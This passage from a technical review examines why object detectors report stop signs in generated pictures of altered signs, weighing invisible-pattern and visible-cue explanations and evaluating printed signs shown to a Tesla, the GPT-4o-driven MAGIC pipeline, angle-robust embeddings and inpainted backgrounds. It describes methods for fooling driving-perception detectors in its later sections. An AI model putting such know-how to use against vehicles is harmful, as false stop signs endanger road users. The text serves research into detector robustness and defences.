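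Under those conditions, eight detectors reported a stop sign in 15% of cases on average when the word "STOP" was missing and in 46% when it was visible. YOLO11's rates were 12% and 44%, so the newer detector was also affected. YOLOv5, which was also in the original study, had rates of 8% and 40%. The lower rates do not show that detectors have improved, because the set-up was so different from the original study's.

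There is even less evidence for newer generators. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used Google's Imagen 3 to make 5,453 aerial images of vehicles, and tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet on them. People confirmed the bounding boxes, which solves the problem of label validity. But the prompts varied the scene, season and weather around ordinary vehicles and did not ask for vehicles with the wrong shape or colour, so the results cannot show whether a detector would still recognise a current generator's blue square stop sign.

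Detection rates for current generators could be higher or lower than the old ones. A generator that follows prompts more closely would draw fewer ordinary stop signs when prompted for altered ones, which should lower the detection rate. It might also draw the plain objects more clearly, so that detectors miss fewer of them.

However, pictures from newer generators are not always closer to photographs in the ways that matter to a detector. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained Faster R-CNN on generated pictures and tested it on photographs. The detector scored an AP of 11.9 when trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, but only 3.1 with pictures from Qwen-Image, released in 2025. Training on photographs gave 20.2. This is the reverse of running a COCO-trained detector on generated pictures, so the results do not predict detection rates on such pictures. But they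 make it risky to assume that a detector will have less trouble with pictures from a newer generator.

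## Explanations for why detectors still see the prompted object

There are two main explanations for why a detector might report a stop sign in a generated picture of a blue square with "hello" on it. Sato and colleagues suspect that generators add patterns that mean nothing to people but that networks associate with stop signs. The other explanation is that the pictures keep visible cues, such as a flat panel with large letters on a pole, and that detectors rely on these cues more than people do. If so, a photograph of a similar object should also cause a false alarm, whereas under the first explanation the false alarms may be peculiar to generated pictures.

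### Non-robust features

The first explanation borrows an idea from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who studied the faint perturbations that fool image classifiers. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

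$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if some correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards anything that helps predict the label, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

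To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they took a picture of a dog, perturbed it faintly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new classifier only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it classified 63.3% correctly when they picked the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when every class always got the same wrong label, so that the visible features suggested the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

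They also built the opposite, a "robustified" training set. They started with a classifier made resistant to perturbations by adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until this classifier's internal features matched those of the original. The new images therefore contain mainly the features the robust classifier uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images resisted perturbations much better than usual.

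Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbed images that exploit a flaw in one network rather than a feature of the data. Such bugs are a poor explanation here because the detectors agree too often. YOLOv3 detects 84% of DeepFloyd IF's 50 stop signs with altered text and Faster R-CNN detects 96%, so at least 80% of the signs are detected by both.

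Sato and colleagues apply the idea to generators, arguing that a generator adds the non-robust features of a stop sign whenever the prompt contains "stop sign", even if it draws a blue square. Presumably it learned these features from pictures captioned "stop sign".

However, they use the term differently from Ilyas and colleagues. They call shape, colour, text and pattern the "robust features", and write that anything else the detectors respond to could count as non-robust by definition. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a pole or a white border is also a robust feature, because no faint perturbation can erase it. Changing the four features therefore still leaves other visible features that detectors could respond to.

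### An older generator and a spelling test

Sato and colleagues ran four tests of possible causes. They first tested whether generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading type of image generator before diffusion models, have the same effect. They used BigSleep, which steers a GAN called BigGAN with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. With all four features altered, the five detectors reported a stop sign in 7.5% of BigSleep's pictures on average, compared with 28% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 32% for DeepFloyd IF. Sato and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may be better at adding non-robust features.

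But DALL-E 2 is also a diffusion model, and its rate is 6%. People hardly ever recognised the object in BigSleep's pictures, so the pole, panel and letters were probably missing too. Both explanations therefore predict a low rate for BigSleep.

The second test compared how well the generators draw text. Sato and colleagues had each generator make 20 pictures of each of five words ("hello", "welcome", "goodbye", "script" and "stop"). They ran a text-recognition program on the pictures and counted the letter changes needed to turn its output into the right word. DeepFloyd IF was the most accurate, followed by DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and BigSleep. The generators rank in the same order by average detection rate for stop signs, and Sato and colleagues suggest that a generator that can draw letters may also be able to draw subtle non-robust patterns.

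Two rankings of four generators would match by chance once in 24 times, so a match is weak evidence. The averages also include the plain prompts. With all features altered, DALL-E 2 drops from second place to last. The order also doesn't hold for the other two classes. Averaged over all prompts, Stable Diffusion 2 has a higher rate than DALL-E 2 for hydrants (57% against 51%) and the highest of the three diffusion models for horses (69%). Even a perfect match would not favour invisible patterns as the explanation, since a generator that draws letters well probably draws the rest of a sign well too.

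### Robustified classifiers

In the third and most direct test, Sato and colleagues cropped objects out of COCO photographs and robustified 500 crops per class. They trained one ResNet-50 classifier on the robustified crops and another on normal crops, then ran both on the generated pictures. If non-robust features cause the false alarms, the classifier trained on robustified crops should label fewer of the altered pictures as stop signs than the other does.

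On average, its rate drops by 31 percentage points between the plain prompt and the fully altered one, compared with 15 for the normal classifier. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each classifier assigned to the prompted class. The hydrant results come from Sato and colleagues' supplement.

| Class | Generator | Robustified: plain | Robustified: all altered | Drop | Normal: plain | Normal: all altered | Drop |
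|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | DALL-E 2 | 100 | 34 | 66 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Stop sign | Stable Diffusion 2 | 78 | 58 | 20 | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Stop sign | DeepFloyd IF | 100 | 92 | 8 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Fire hydrant | DALL-E 2 | 66 | 10 | 56 | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Fire hydrant | Stable Diffusion 2 | 96 | 42 | 54 | 96 | 38 | 58 |
| Fire hydrant | DeepFloyd IF | 82 | 20 | 62 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

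Three quarters of the difference for stop signs comes from DALL-E 2, whose fully altered signs detectors rarely report anyway. For each of the other two generators, the drops differ by six points, or three pictures out of 50. For hydrants, only DeepFloyd IF's pictures show a larger drop with the robustified classifier. (The supplement gives the normal classifier's average drop for hydrants as 39 points, but the three rows average 42.)

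The horse test failed. The robustified classifier recognised only 26% of the horses generated from plain prompts, and Sato and colleagues found that the robustified horse images did not look like horses. They point out that Ilyas and colleagues designed the method for CIFAR-10, not to analyse generated pictures.

Where the robustified classifier's rate drops more, the reason may be a greater reliance on shape rather than non-robust features. Robustified images come from an adversarially trained network, and *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that such networks rely more on shape than ordinary ones do. The fully altered prompt describes a square, and a classifier that relies more on shape should reject more squares, whether or not the images contain non-robust features.

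The robustified classifier still labels 61% of the fully altered pictures as stop signs, and 92% of those from DeepFloyd IF. This suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on non-robust features, but the classifier may well still use them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the robustifying method on CIFAR-10 and attacked the resulting classifiers with a stronger set of perturbations. In one case, accuracy under attack was only about 12%. The test therefore cannot settle how much of the effect depends on non-robust features.

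Li and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on images that contained only non-robust features, then tested how well its internal features could classify pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the model reached 14% of the accuracy it had after training on the original images. With only robust features, it reached 86%. A network trained on labels reached 65% with non-robust features. This is some evidence against the idea that generators pick up the same non-robust features as detectors, but a diffusion model could reproduce a pattern in its pictures without having learned internal features that are good for classification.

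### Split training data

In the fourth test, Sato and colleagues checked whether the effect arises because generators and detectors learned from the same photographs. If DALL-E 2 trained on COCO, for example, both it and the detectors might have picked up accidental noise in those pictures. They split three datasets in half: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10. They trained a small diffusion model and a simple classifier on each half, generated 100 pictures per class, and compared classifiers trained on the same half as the generator with those trained on the other half.

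It made little difference to accuracy, with gaps of 0 for MNIST, 0.01 for FashionMNIST, and at most 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that the cause is non-robust features, not shared data.

The first part of that conclusion is plausible, at least for noise in individual pictures. But both halves of a dataset share the same sources, framing and typical backgrounds, so the test doesn't measure patterns that a generator and a detector both learn from photographs of street signs. The datasets are also far simpler than street scenes, and the test didn't include a detector.

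A bigger problem is that all the generated pictures showed ordinary digits, clothes, animals and vehicles. A classifier that labels a generated 7 as a 7 is correct. The test contains no altered objects, so it can't show what causes false alarms on them. The second half of the conclusion therefore does not follow.

### Visible cues

Sato and colleagues argue that the results cannot be a coincidence, because detectors label objects as stop signs even when they are blue, purple or green and not even roughly octagonal. But for detectors trained on COCO, the choice of classes may explain this. The 2014 release left out the "street sign" category, so "stop sign" is the only class for a sign with writing on it. Detectors can still treat other signs as background, and their training images contain many unlabelled ones. The classifiers in the robustified test could not treat a sign as background.

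The detection rates also depend heavily on what the prompt changes. For DALL-E 2's stop signs, the average rate falls from 95% with the plain prompt to 6% when all four features change, although "stop sign" stays in the prompt. If those two words alone added the invisible patterns, the rate should fall less. The hypothesis could still hold if a longer prompt weakens the influence of each word and so adds fewer patterns.

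One reason networks might accept an object with the wrong shape is that they rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, while people tend to go by the shape.

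Later work disputes how much this shows. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that such pictures show which cue a network follows when two conflict, but not how much it needs either cue in an ordinary picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the original pictures gave texture an advantage by spreading it over the background as well.

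Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away the texture but kept the edges, a ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, the network retained only 28%, while people retained 76%. With a 3-by-3 grid, which mainly disrupts the overall outline, the network retained 83%. Newer training methods raised the 6-by-6 figure from 28% to 62%.

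Reliance on local shape fits the stop sign results better than reliance on texture does. A blue square sign with "hello" on it has the wrong outline, but it still has straight borders, letters on a flat panel and the top of a pole. However, Burgert and colleagues tested classifiers, and detectors may rely on other cues.

*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) reports that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, the set of natural adversarial photographs, contain textures that are not typical of the object's true class. This supports the texture explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the method identifies the texture from the classifier's own output. If the classifier labels a dragonfly as a honeycomb, the method selects the texture that produces the most similar output, which is likely to be a honeycomb texture. A high percentage is therefore almost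 inevitable for misclassified pictures. On ordinary photographs, people picked the same texture as the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

The setting may also matter. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of objects with usual and unusual neighbours. Models from five families, including recent detectors, scored 5 to 11 points lower with unusual neighbours. *ContextShift* (2026) cites earlier evidence that classifiers can sometimes name an object from the background alone. Still, a detector that misses a cow on a beach does not necessarily report one in an empty field, and false alarms on altered signs would require an error more like reporting the absent cow.

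Visible cues are the more likely explanation for most of the false alarms. This explanation needs no extra assumption about generators, and it accounts for why the rates change so much with the visible features. But the evidence is indirect, and invisible patterns may also contribute.

### Between the two explanations

The two explanations may overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. For a stop sign, such a part might be the corner of a white letter. People can see that corner but would not call the object a stop sign because of it.

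Other recent work looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks represent features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can change one by altering many unrelated ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the older account by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

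A third explanation is that the images a network confidently calls a cat vary in far more ways than the images people would call a cat, and are therefore vastly more numerous. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. For CIFAR-10, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along roughly 20. Even the most robust of the 18 networks they compared had this mismatch with human perception.

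All three accounts make it less surprising that a detector reports objects that people don't see. But they concern images optimised to fool a network, and prompting alone involves no such optimisation. Visible cues also easily explain why a picture from a "stop sign" prompt would set off the stop sign class rather than, say, the toaster class, and these accounts do not.

### How to separate the explanations

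Sato and colleagues report no results for the most useful control, which is the same prompt without the object's name. "Blue square sign with 'hello' on it" should produce a similar object without asking for a stop sign. People would first have to pick pairs of pictures that look equally unlike a stop sign, because dropping the word "stop" may also change what is visible. Three other tests would help:

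| Test | If invisible patterns are the cause | If visible cues are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "stop" from the prompt and match the pictures by eye | Far fewer reports | About as many reports |
| Photograph a real blue square sign with "hello" on it | Few reports | About as many reports |
| Repaint the pole and street but keep the sign's pixels | Little change | Fewer reports, if those cues matter |
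| Add faint noise or compress the picture slightly | Far fewer reports | Little change |

The photograph is the cleanest test because it involves no generator. The repainting test covers only cues outside the sign, and the repainting generator could add its own patterns. Noise and compression also damage fine visible details, so a tester should check that the detector still finds ordinary stop signs after the same treatment.

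Ma and colleagues applied noise, blur and compression to signs they had optimised to fool YOLOv5. At high strength, most of these treatments reduced the false alarms, but some signs still fooled the detector. Because these signs were optimised, the result is weak evidence about signs made from a prompt alone. Ma and colleagues say it is poorly understood why generated signs fool so many different detectors.

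### Proposed defences

Sato and colleagues suggest checking stop signs by running a text-reading program on each detected sign and rejecting it if the word "STOP" is missing. On DeepFloyd IF's pictures with altered text, the check caught 92% of the altered signs, with 4% false positives. When the prompt changed one of the other features, the share it caught fell to as little as 40%, since a blue stop sign, for example, may still say "STOP".

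The check removes false alarms, but it can also reject a real stop sign, which a driverless car would then ignore. The 4% figure also comes from the generator that spells best. Real signs may be harder to read because they are far away, dirty or partly hidden, and the check doesn't work for objects without text, such as horses.

Other defences can do much more harm to the detection of ordinary signs. Ma and colleagues tested NutNet, which looks for suspicious patches in a picture. It cut the success rate of their optimised signs to 44%, but the detector found only 4% of ordinary signs. With NAPGuard, a more conservative defence of the same type, the detector still found 97% of ordinary signs, but 83% of the attacks succeeded.

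The other defence that Sato and colleagues propose is robustified training, which they call only a mitigation. Their robustified classifier still accepted most of the altered stop signs, and it recognised fewer of the plain hydrants than the normal classifier (81% against 97%). Full adversarial training may not help much either. *NatADiff*, which uses a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards natural adversarial images, found that adversarial training gave no meaningful protection.

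If visible cues are the main cause, it would be better to train detectors on pictures in which those cues mislead. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into training photographs next to things they rarely appear with. This narrowed the gap between usual and unusual neighbours by up to 1.6 points on COCO photographs and by up to 23 points on generated scenes. For stop signs, the equivalent would be to add many other signs, including blue square ones, to the training photographs and give them their own class.

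## Generated signs printed and placed in street scenes

The detection rates so far come mostly from generated pictures that fill the whole image. On a road, the same picture would take up only a small part of the camera's view, its distance and angle would change, and its colours would depend on the printer. Some false alarms still occur under these conditions, but many don't, and a picture that causes one in one street may not do so in another.

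### Eleven prints and a Tesla

Sato and colleagues printed 11 generated pictures and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign to the driver for eight of them. The researchers used an ordinary printer and sheets of normal paper taped together, and they did not tailor the pictures to Tesla's software. The test is good evidence that these false alarms are not limited to research detectors.

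The result is much weaker evidence of how common such pictures are. With only 11 prints, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that fool the car runs from 43% to 90%, and this assumes a random sample. Sato and colleagues chose the pictures by the confidence scores of their research detectors, especially YOLOv5, which detects the fewest altered signs. Pictures chosen at random would probably have fooled the car less often. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), three of whom worked on both papers, report in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that the team tried each picture only once.

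It is also unclear what people would see in the prints. Those that fooled the car include pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, Adobe Firefly and Google Duet, but the survey of 82 people covered only DeepFloyd IF and BigSleep. One generator's pictures fooled the car even with the plain prompt. Sato and colleagues write that these pictures did not look like stop signs, but they did not ask anyone else. They also report no control prints, such as a photograph of an ordinary blue sign, so the test cannot show whether it matters that the pictures were generated.

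The prints worked less well at other distances. Sato and colleagues conclude that the prints may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car, but they do not rule out an effect on one. They recorded what the car's display showed but not whether the car braked. They told Tesla about the problem before publishing and kept the prints out of sight of other Teslas on public roads.

### The same pictures in street photographs

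*MAGIC* describes a more controlled test of the pictures that Sato and colleagues released. The researchers pasted each picture into a street photograph and onto a black background, at the same size and position. YOLOv5 generally reported fewer stop signs in the street photographs than on the black backgrounds. The drop occurred with pictures from both Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, but its size depended on the prompt.

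The pasted pixels were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the surroundings. Results also varied between streets. YOLOv5 detected one picture as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one street but not in another, even though its size and position were the same in both. If invisible patterns in the generated picture caused the false alarms on their own, the choice of street should matter less.

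The researchers tried nine positions and four sizes. The detector's confidence for large pictures was about the same at every position. For small ones it varied a lot, and the best positions differed by picture and scene. This variation matters because most signs in a driver's view are small.

*MAGIC* counts every reported stop sign as an error, but altered prompts sometimes still produce a sign that says "STOP". For those pictures, a lower rate in the street means more missed signs, not fewer false alarms. The pasting test by Ma and colleagues avoids this problem by separating out the pictures without the word. Detectors reported a stop sign in 15% of those wordless cases on average, but the rate varied widely. It was 2% for YOLOv3 and 44% for Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN.

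### Pictures made for a particular street

The rest of *MAGIC* describes a system that makes a new picture for each scene, using three agents built on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. One writes a prompt for the image generator, and another chooses where to put the picture and how large to make it. The third runs the detector, has a language model score how natural the result looks, and suggests changes. The cycle repeats until both the detector and naturalness scores are high enough.

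The researchers tried the system on six photographs from car-mounted cameras. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each detector reported as a stop sign, averaged over the six scenes, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. RT-DETR is a faster descendant of DETR, and YOLOv10 is a YOLO model from 2024.

| Pictures | Position | YOLOv5 | RT-DETR | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, all features altered | Random | 5 | 14 | 3 |
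| Released, text altered | Random | 42 | 62 | 28 |
| Released, text altered | Chosen by the agent | 45 | 64 | 34 |
| Made by the full system | Chosen by the agent | 80 | 91 | 82 |

Most of the gain depends on feedback from the detector. In two of the scenes, the prompt-writing agent alone fooled the three detectors an average of 3% and 1% of the time. Adding only the placement agent raised both rates to 5%, while adding only the detector's feedback raised them to 45% and 50%. All three agents together raised them to 81% and 84%.

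The system therefore searches for pictures using the detector's scores as a guide, so its rates do not measure how often such pictures occur without such a search. The rates also depend on the threshold. In one scene, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the average rate from 81% to 59%, and YOLOv10's rate from 74% to 46%.

The bigger problem is that the labels may not be valid, because *MAGIC* reports no test of whether people see stop signs in the new pictures. It reports naturalness scores of 0.89 to 0.99 for these pictures, compared with 0.20 to 0.40 for released pictures in random positions. But a language model assigned the scores, and the system had been searching for pictures that score well.

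The search may sometimes produce ordinary stop signs. *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used MAGIC's prompt-writing agent in its experiments and published several of the agent's prompts, including one that describes a red octagon with the word "STOP" in white letters. If the generator follows that prompt, a detector that reports a stop sign is right. Nobody has counted how many of MAGIC's successes are of this kind.

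The researchers also printed some of the pictures and photographed them at a bus stop, beside a road near a college and in a few other places. All three detectors still reported stop signs, generally with lower confidence than in the digital versions, and YOLOv10 was the hardest to fool. *MAGIC* presents these as individual examples, so they don't show how often the printed pictures fool the detectors. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test different weather, darkness or noisy cameras.

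### Viewing angle

Ji and colleagues measured how the false alarms depend on the viewing angle. They took 50 pictures for each of the 15 altered prompts, warped them digitally to imitate views from one side to the other in one-degree steps, and pasted them into a scene. For most prompts, the detector's confidence was highest from the front and fell towards both sides. Only a few prompts produced strong false alarms.

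Part of this fall is due to geometry. A flat sign looks half as wide from 60° as from the front, so a real stop sign also becomes harder to detect. Averaged over all angles and five detectors, the detection rate was 60% for plain prompts, which serve as a rough comparison, 50% with altered text and 28% with every feature altered.

The researchers then added wording to the prompts to say that the sign should be detectable from many angles, and the detection rates mostly fell. For the plain prompt, the average dropped from 60% to between 34% and 50%, and was lowest when the extra wording came first. Of the 18 averages that Ji and colleagues report, 16 fell and two rose slightly, although they write that the additions consistently made the results worse.

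They conclude that the generator's text encoder cannot interpret such an abstract goal. This is plausible, since the encoder learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows, not how a detector will respond to it. But the extra words may also have weakened the influence of "stop sign", regardless of their meaning. Adding irrelevant wording of the same length would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

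A learned text embedding did help. Ji and colleagues added an invented word to the text encoder's vocabulary and trained its vector while leaving the generator unchanged. During training, the program generated a sign from a prompt containing the new word, warped the image to imitate nine viewing angles and ran YOLOv5 on each view. Wherever the confidence was too low, it used the detector's gradients to adjust the vector. The trained word can go into other stop sign prompts without further training.

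The next table shows the average detection rate over all angles and five detectors, in percent.

| Test | Source of the prompts | Without the new word | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, six scenes | Sato and colleagues | 24 | 36 |
| Digital, six scenes | *MAGIC* | 26 | 33 |
| Printed, one road | Sato and colleagues | 28 | 52 |
| Printed, one road | *MAGIC* | 23 | 66 |

The printed signs did better than the digital ones, which is odd because printing normally loses detail. The printed test left out the steepest angles, which makes detection easier. It also used only 25 pictures of each kind, which Ji and colleagues selected by hand. In a smaller test with ten pictures in each of three places, the new word raised the rate for Sato and colleagues' prompts by 15 to 20 percentage points.

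The gain was largest for YOLOv5, the detector used in training, whose rate on the printed signs rose from 15% to 61%. YOLOv10's rate also rose, from 22% to 42%, so the new word's effect is not due only to a weakness specific to YOLOv5.

The new word may make the signs look more like stop signs. It raised YOLOv5's rate from 21% to 62% when the prompt altered only the colour, and "red" was the closest to the new vector of the colour words that Ji and colleagues compared with it, though the similarity was weak and "green" and "blue" were nearly as close. If the new word turns a blue sign red again, some of the extra reports are correct. It also raised the average rate for plain prompts from 60% to 76%, which probably means fewer missed signs. Ji and colleagues did not ask people what they saw, so it is unknown how much of the gain consists of false alarms.

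### Distance

For a driver, distance probably matters more than angle. If a sign faces oncoming traffic and stands three metres to the side of the camera's path, the camera records it at about 6° from 30 metres away and 31° from 5 metres away. Steeper angles occur only in the last few metres, so an average over all angles gives them too much weight.

Ji and colleagues compared pictures that filled about 30% of the scene with pictures that filled about 5%. These are the detection rates, again averaged over angles and in percent:

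| Feature altered | Close | Far |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 92 | 87 |
| Shape | 52 | 20 |
| Colour | 68 | 53 |
| Pattern | 69 | 73 |

Detections dropped only slightly for plain prompts, so the detectors could still find a stop sign at the smaller size. Consistent with the explanation based on visible cues, false alarms on signs of the wrong shape fell much faster, perhaps because the outline is one of the few cues left when the details blur.

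But even the "far" signs were large. In a photograph of 1,600 by 900 pixels, 5% of the area is a square about 270 pixels wide. If the camera has a horizontal field of view of 60°, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears that large only when it is about four metres away. The results therefore provide little evidence about detection at the distances where a car has to decide whether to brake.

Ma and colleagues tested longer distances outdoors, but with signs optimised to fool YOLOv5. In sunlight and from straight ahead, Faster R-CNN reported a stop sign in every frame within 30 metres. YOLOv4 did so in every frame within 5 metres, but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Across distances and angles, YOLOv5 reported a stop sign in an average of 85% of frames on a sunny day and 48% at night. The tests show that false alarms can occur at a distance, but these figures do not apply to pictures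 made from a prompt alone.

### From one frame to a moving car

Ma and colleagues compared their optimised sign with pictures prompted using Sato and colleagues' method in a driving simulator. The optimised sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs. The prompted pictures never did, with or without the word "STOP" (the interval for the stopping rate is 0% to 28% for each kind). Ma and colleagues suggest that the car detected the weaker signs too late to react, but they demonstrate this only with an older, pixel-optimised sign, so it remains a guess for the prompted pictures.

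A real car may react differently, because it may keep a sign in memory after the sign is out of view. Wang and colleagues showed real signs to four commercial cars for one or three seconds, hid the signs for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory. Of the two cars that recognise stop signs, only one kept them in memory.

Memory makes false alarms more likely to matter and missed objects less likely to. Wang and colleagues divide the approach to a sign into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it detects. In the simplest case, the detector errs with the same probability $x$ in every stretch, independently of the others. One false alarm anywhere is enough, whereas a real sign stays hidden only if the detector misses it every time:

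$$P(\text{false alarm})=1-(1-x)^m,\qquad P(\text{missed object})=x^m$$

With $x=0.15$ and five stretches, the chance of a false alarm rises to 56%, and the chance of missing a real sign falls below 0.01%. Wang and colleagues found that hiding real signs from cars is difficult. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and optimised stickers they tried hid the sign, both in tests of the same car. The original studies of these stickers reported an average success rate of 52% on research detectors the stickers were not designed for.

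The 56% is probably too high, because the stretches are not independent. A picture that fails to fool a detector at 20 metres is likely to fail at 15 metres too. If the detector always gave the same result for a given picture, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 15% however many frames the car recorded. The true figure should lie between 15% and 56%, and it also depends on how quickly false alarms decrease with distance.

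A single frontal frame can therefore show that a false alarm is possible, and in a car that stores detected signs, one false detection may be enough to put a stop sign on the display. It cannot show how far away the car would first report the sign, or whether it would brake. One frame is even weaker evidence for missed objects, since the car can still detect the sign in many other frames. To measure either risk, testers would have to drive towards a random sample of prints at normal speed, with ordinary signs for comparison, and record every frame and the car's response.

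## New backgrounds generated around real objects

Another way to make test images is to keep the object from a photograph and replace everything around it using inpainting, which repaints one region of an image and leaves the rest alone. Because the object is real, this method largely avoids the question of whether, for example, a generated blue square counts as a stop sign. People have to judge that, and researchers have rarely asked them to.

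If a photograph of a dog comes from COCO, someone has already drawn a labelled box around the dog. The box and label remain valid on a new background as long as the dog stays the same. If a detector finds the dog on its original lawn but not on a generated beach, it has missed an object that is in the picture. Using the same dog in both pictures also keeps the comparison from being distorted by some dogs being easier to detect than others.

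However, the labels cover only what was in the original photograph. If the generator paints a second dog on the beach, COCO has no box for it, so a correct detection counts as a false positive. If the generator extends the first dog's body, the original box no longer fits. Both problems affect the results below.

### From photograph to test image

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical pipeline. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) traces the object's outline, which gives a mask of the object's pixels. Inverting the mask selects everything except the object. A second model, BLIP-2, captions the photograph, and the tester uses this caption as the prompt or writes a different one. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion then fills the selected area.

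The inpainting model works like an ordinary diffusion model with two extra inputs, the compressed photograph $i$ and the mask $m$. At each step, it predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,i,m)$, where $z_t$ is the noisy picture and $c$ is the prompt. The extra inputs allow it to fit the new background to the object's position and lighting.

The object may still change slightly, because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the whole photograph, including the part it is supposed to keep. Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025) explain in *DinoLizer* that this leaves faint traces in the kept region unless someone pastes the original pixels back. Malik and colleagues do not mention doing this.

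### Detection scores on repainted photographs

Malik and colleagues selected 1,127 photographs from COCO's validation set in which the objects stand out clearly from the background. They made four versions of each with new backgrounds. The first uses a BLIP-2 caption of the photograph as its prompt, so it should show a scene similar to the original. The second and third use prompts for vivid colours or textures, such as "This is a picture of a vivid red background". For the fourth, an optimiser adjusts the background to cause errors in a neural network.

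The tests used DETR and Mask R-CNN, which also traces each object's outline. The table gives their scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Outline AP is calculated from outlines instead of boxes, and average recall is recall averaged over several IoU thresholds.

| Background | Mask R-CNN, box AP | Mask R-CNN, outline AP | DETR, box AP | DETR, average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.99 | 56.29 | 65 | 81 |
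| Caption | 47.40 | 44.75 | 53 | 76 |
| Colour | 48.12 | 45.09 | 52 | 73 |
| Texture | 45.79 | 43.07 | 52 | 71 |
| Optimised | 37.10 | 34.91 | 42 | 62 |

Every new background lowers the scores of both detectors. The original photographs were probably easier than average, since Mask R-CNN, an old model, scores slightly higher on them than the best YOLO26 model does on all of COCO. The losses could be different on more cluttered photographs.

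The most surprising result is that a caption prompt, which only describes the original scene, lowers Mask R-CNN's box AP by 10.6 points, slightly more than a vivid colour prompt does. *ObjectCompose* reports only the worst of the four colour prompts and the worst of the four texture prompts, so a typical colour prompt may lower AP even less. Since a neutral caption lowers AP this much, the loss may come from the repainting rather than from the detector's difficulty with unfamiliar backgrounds.

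### Objects that grow or multiply

Inpainting models often extend an object past its outline. Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, call this object expansion. Among their examples are a bench that turns into a bed and a swan that blends into a rock. They measure expansion by segmenting the object before and after the repainting, which gives the masks $m_i$ and $m_o$:

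$$E=\mathrm{area}(m_o\cup m_i)-\mathrm{area}(m_i)$$

On COCO photographs, the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2 expanded objects by an average of 12% of the image area. Adding a control network reduced this to 4%. Malik and colleagues say they used the same inpainting version without a control network, although their reproducibility statement lists weights from version 1.2.

An expansion of 12% would lower AP a lot. Suppose an object's box covers 20% of the picture and grows to 32%. If a detector draws a perfect box around the enlarged object, that box has an IoU of 20/32, or 0.63, with the old one, which passes only three of COCO's ten IoU thresholds.

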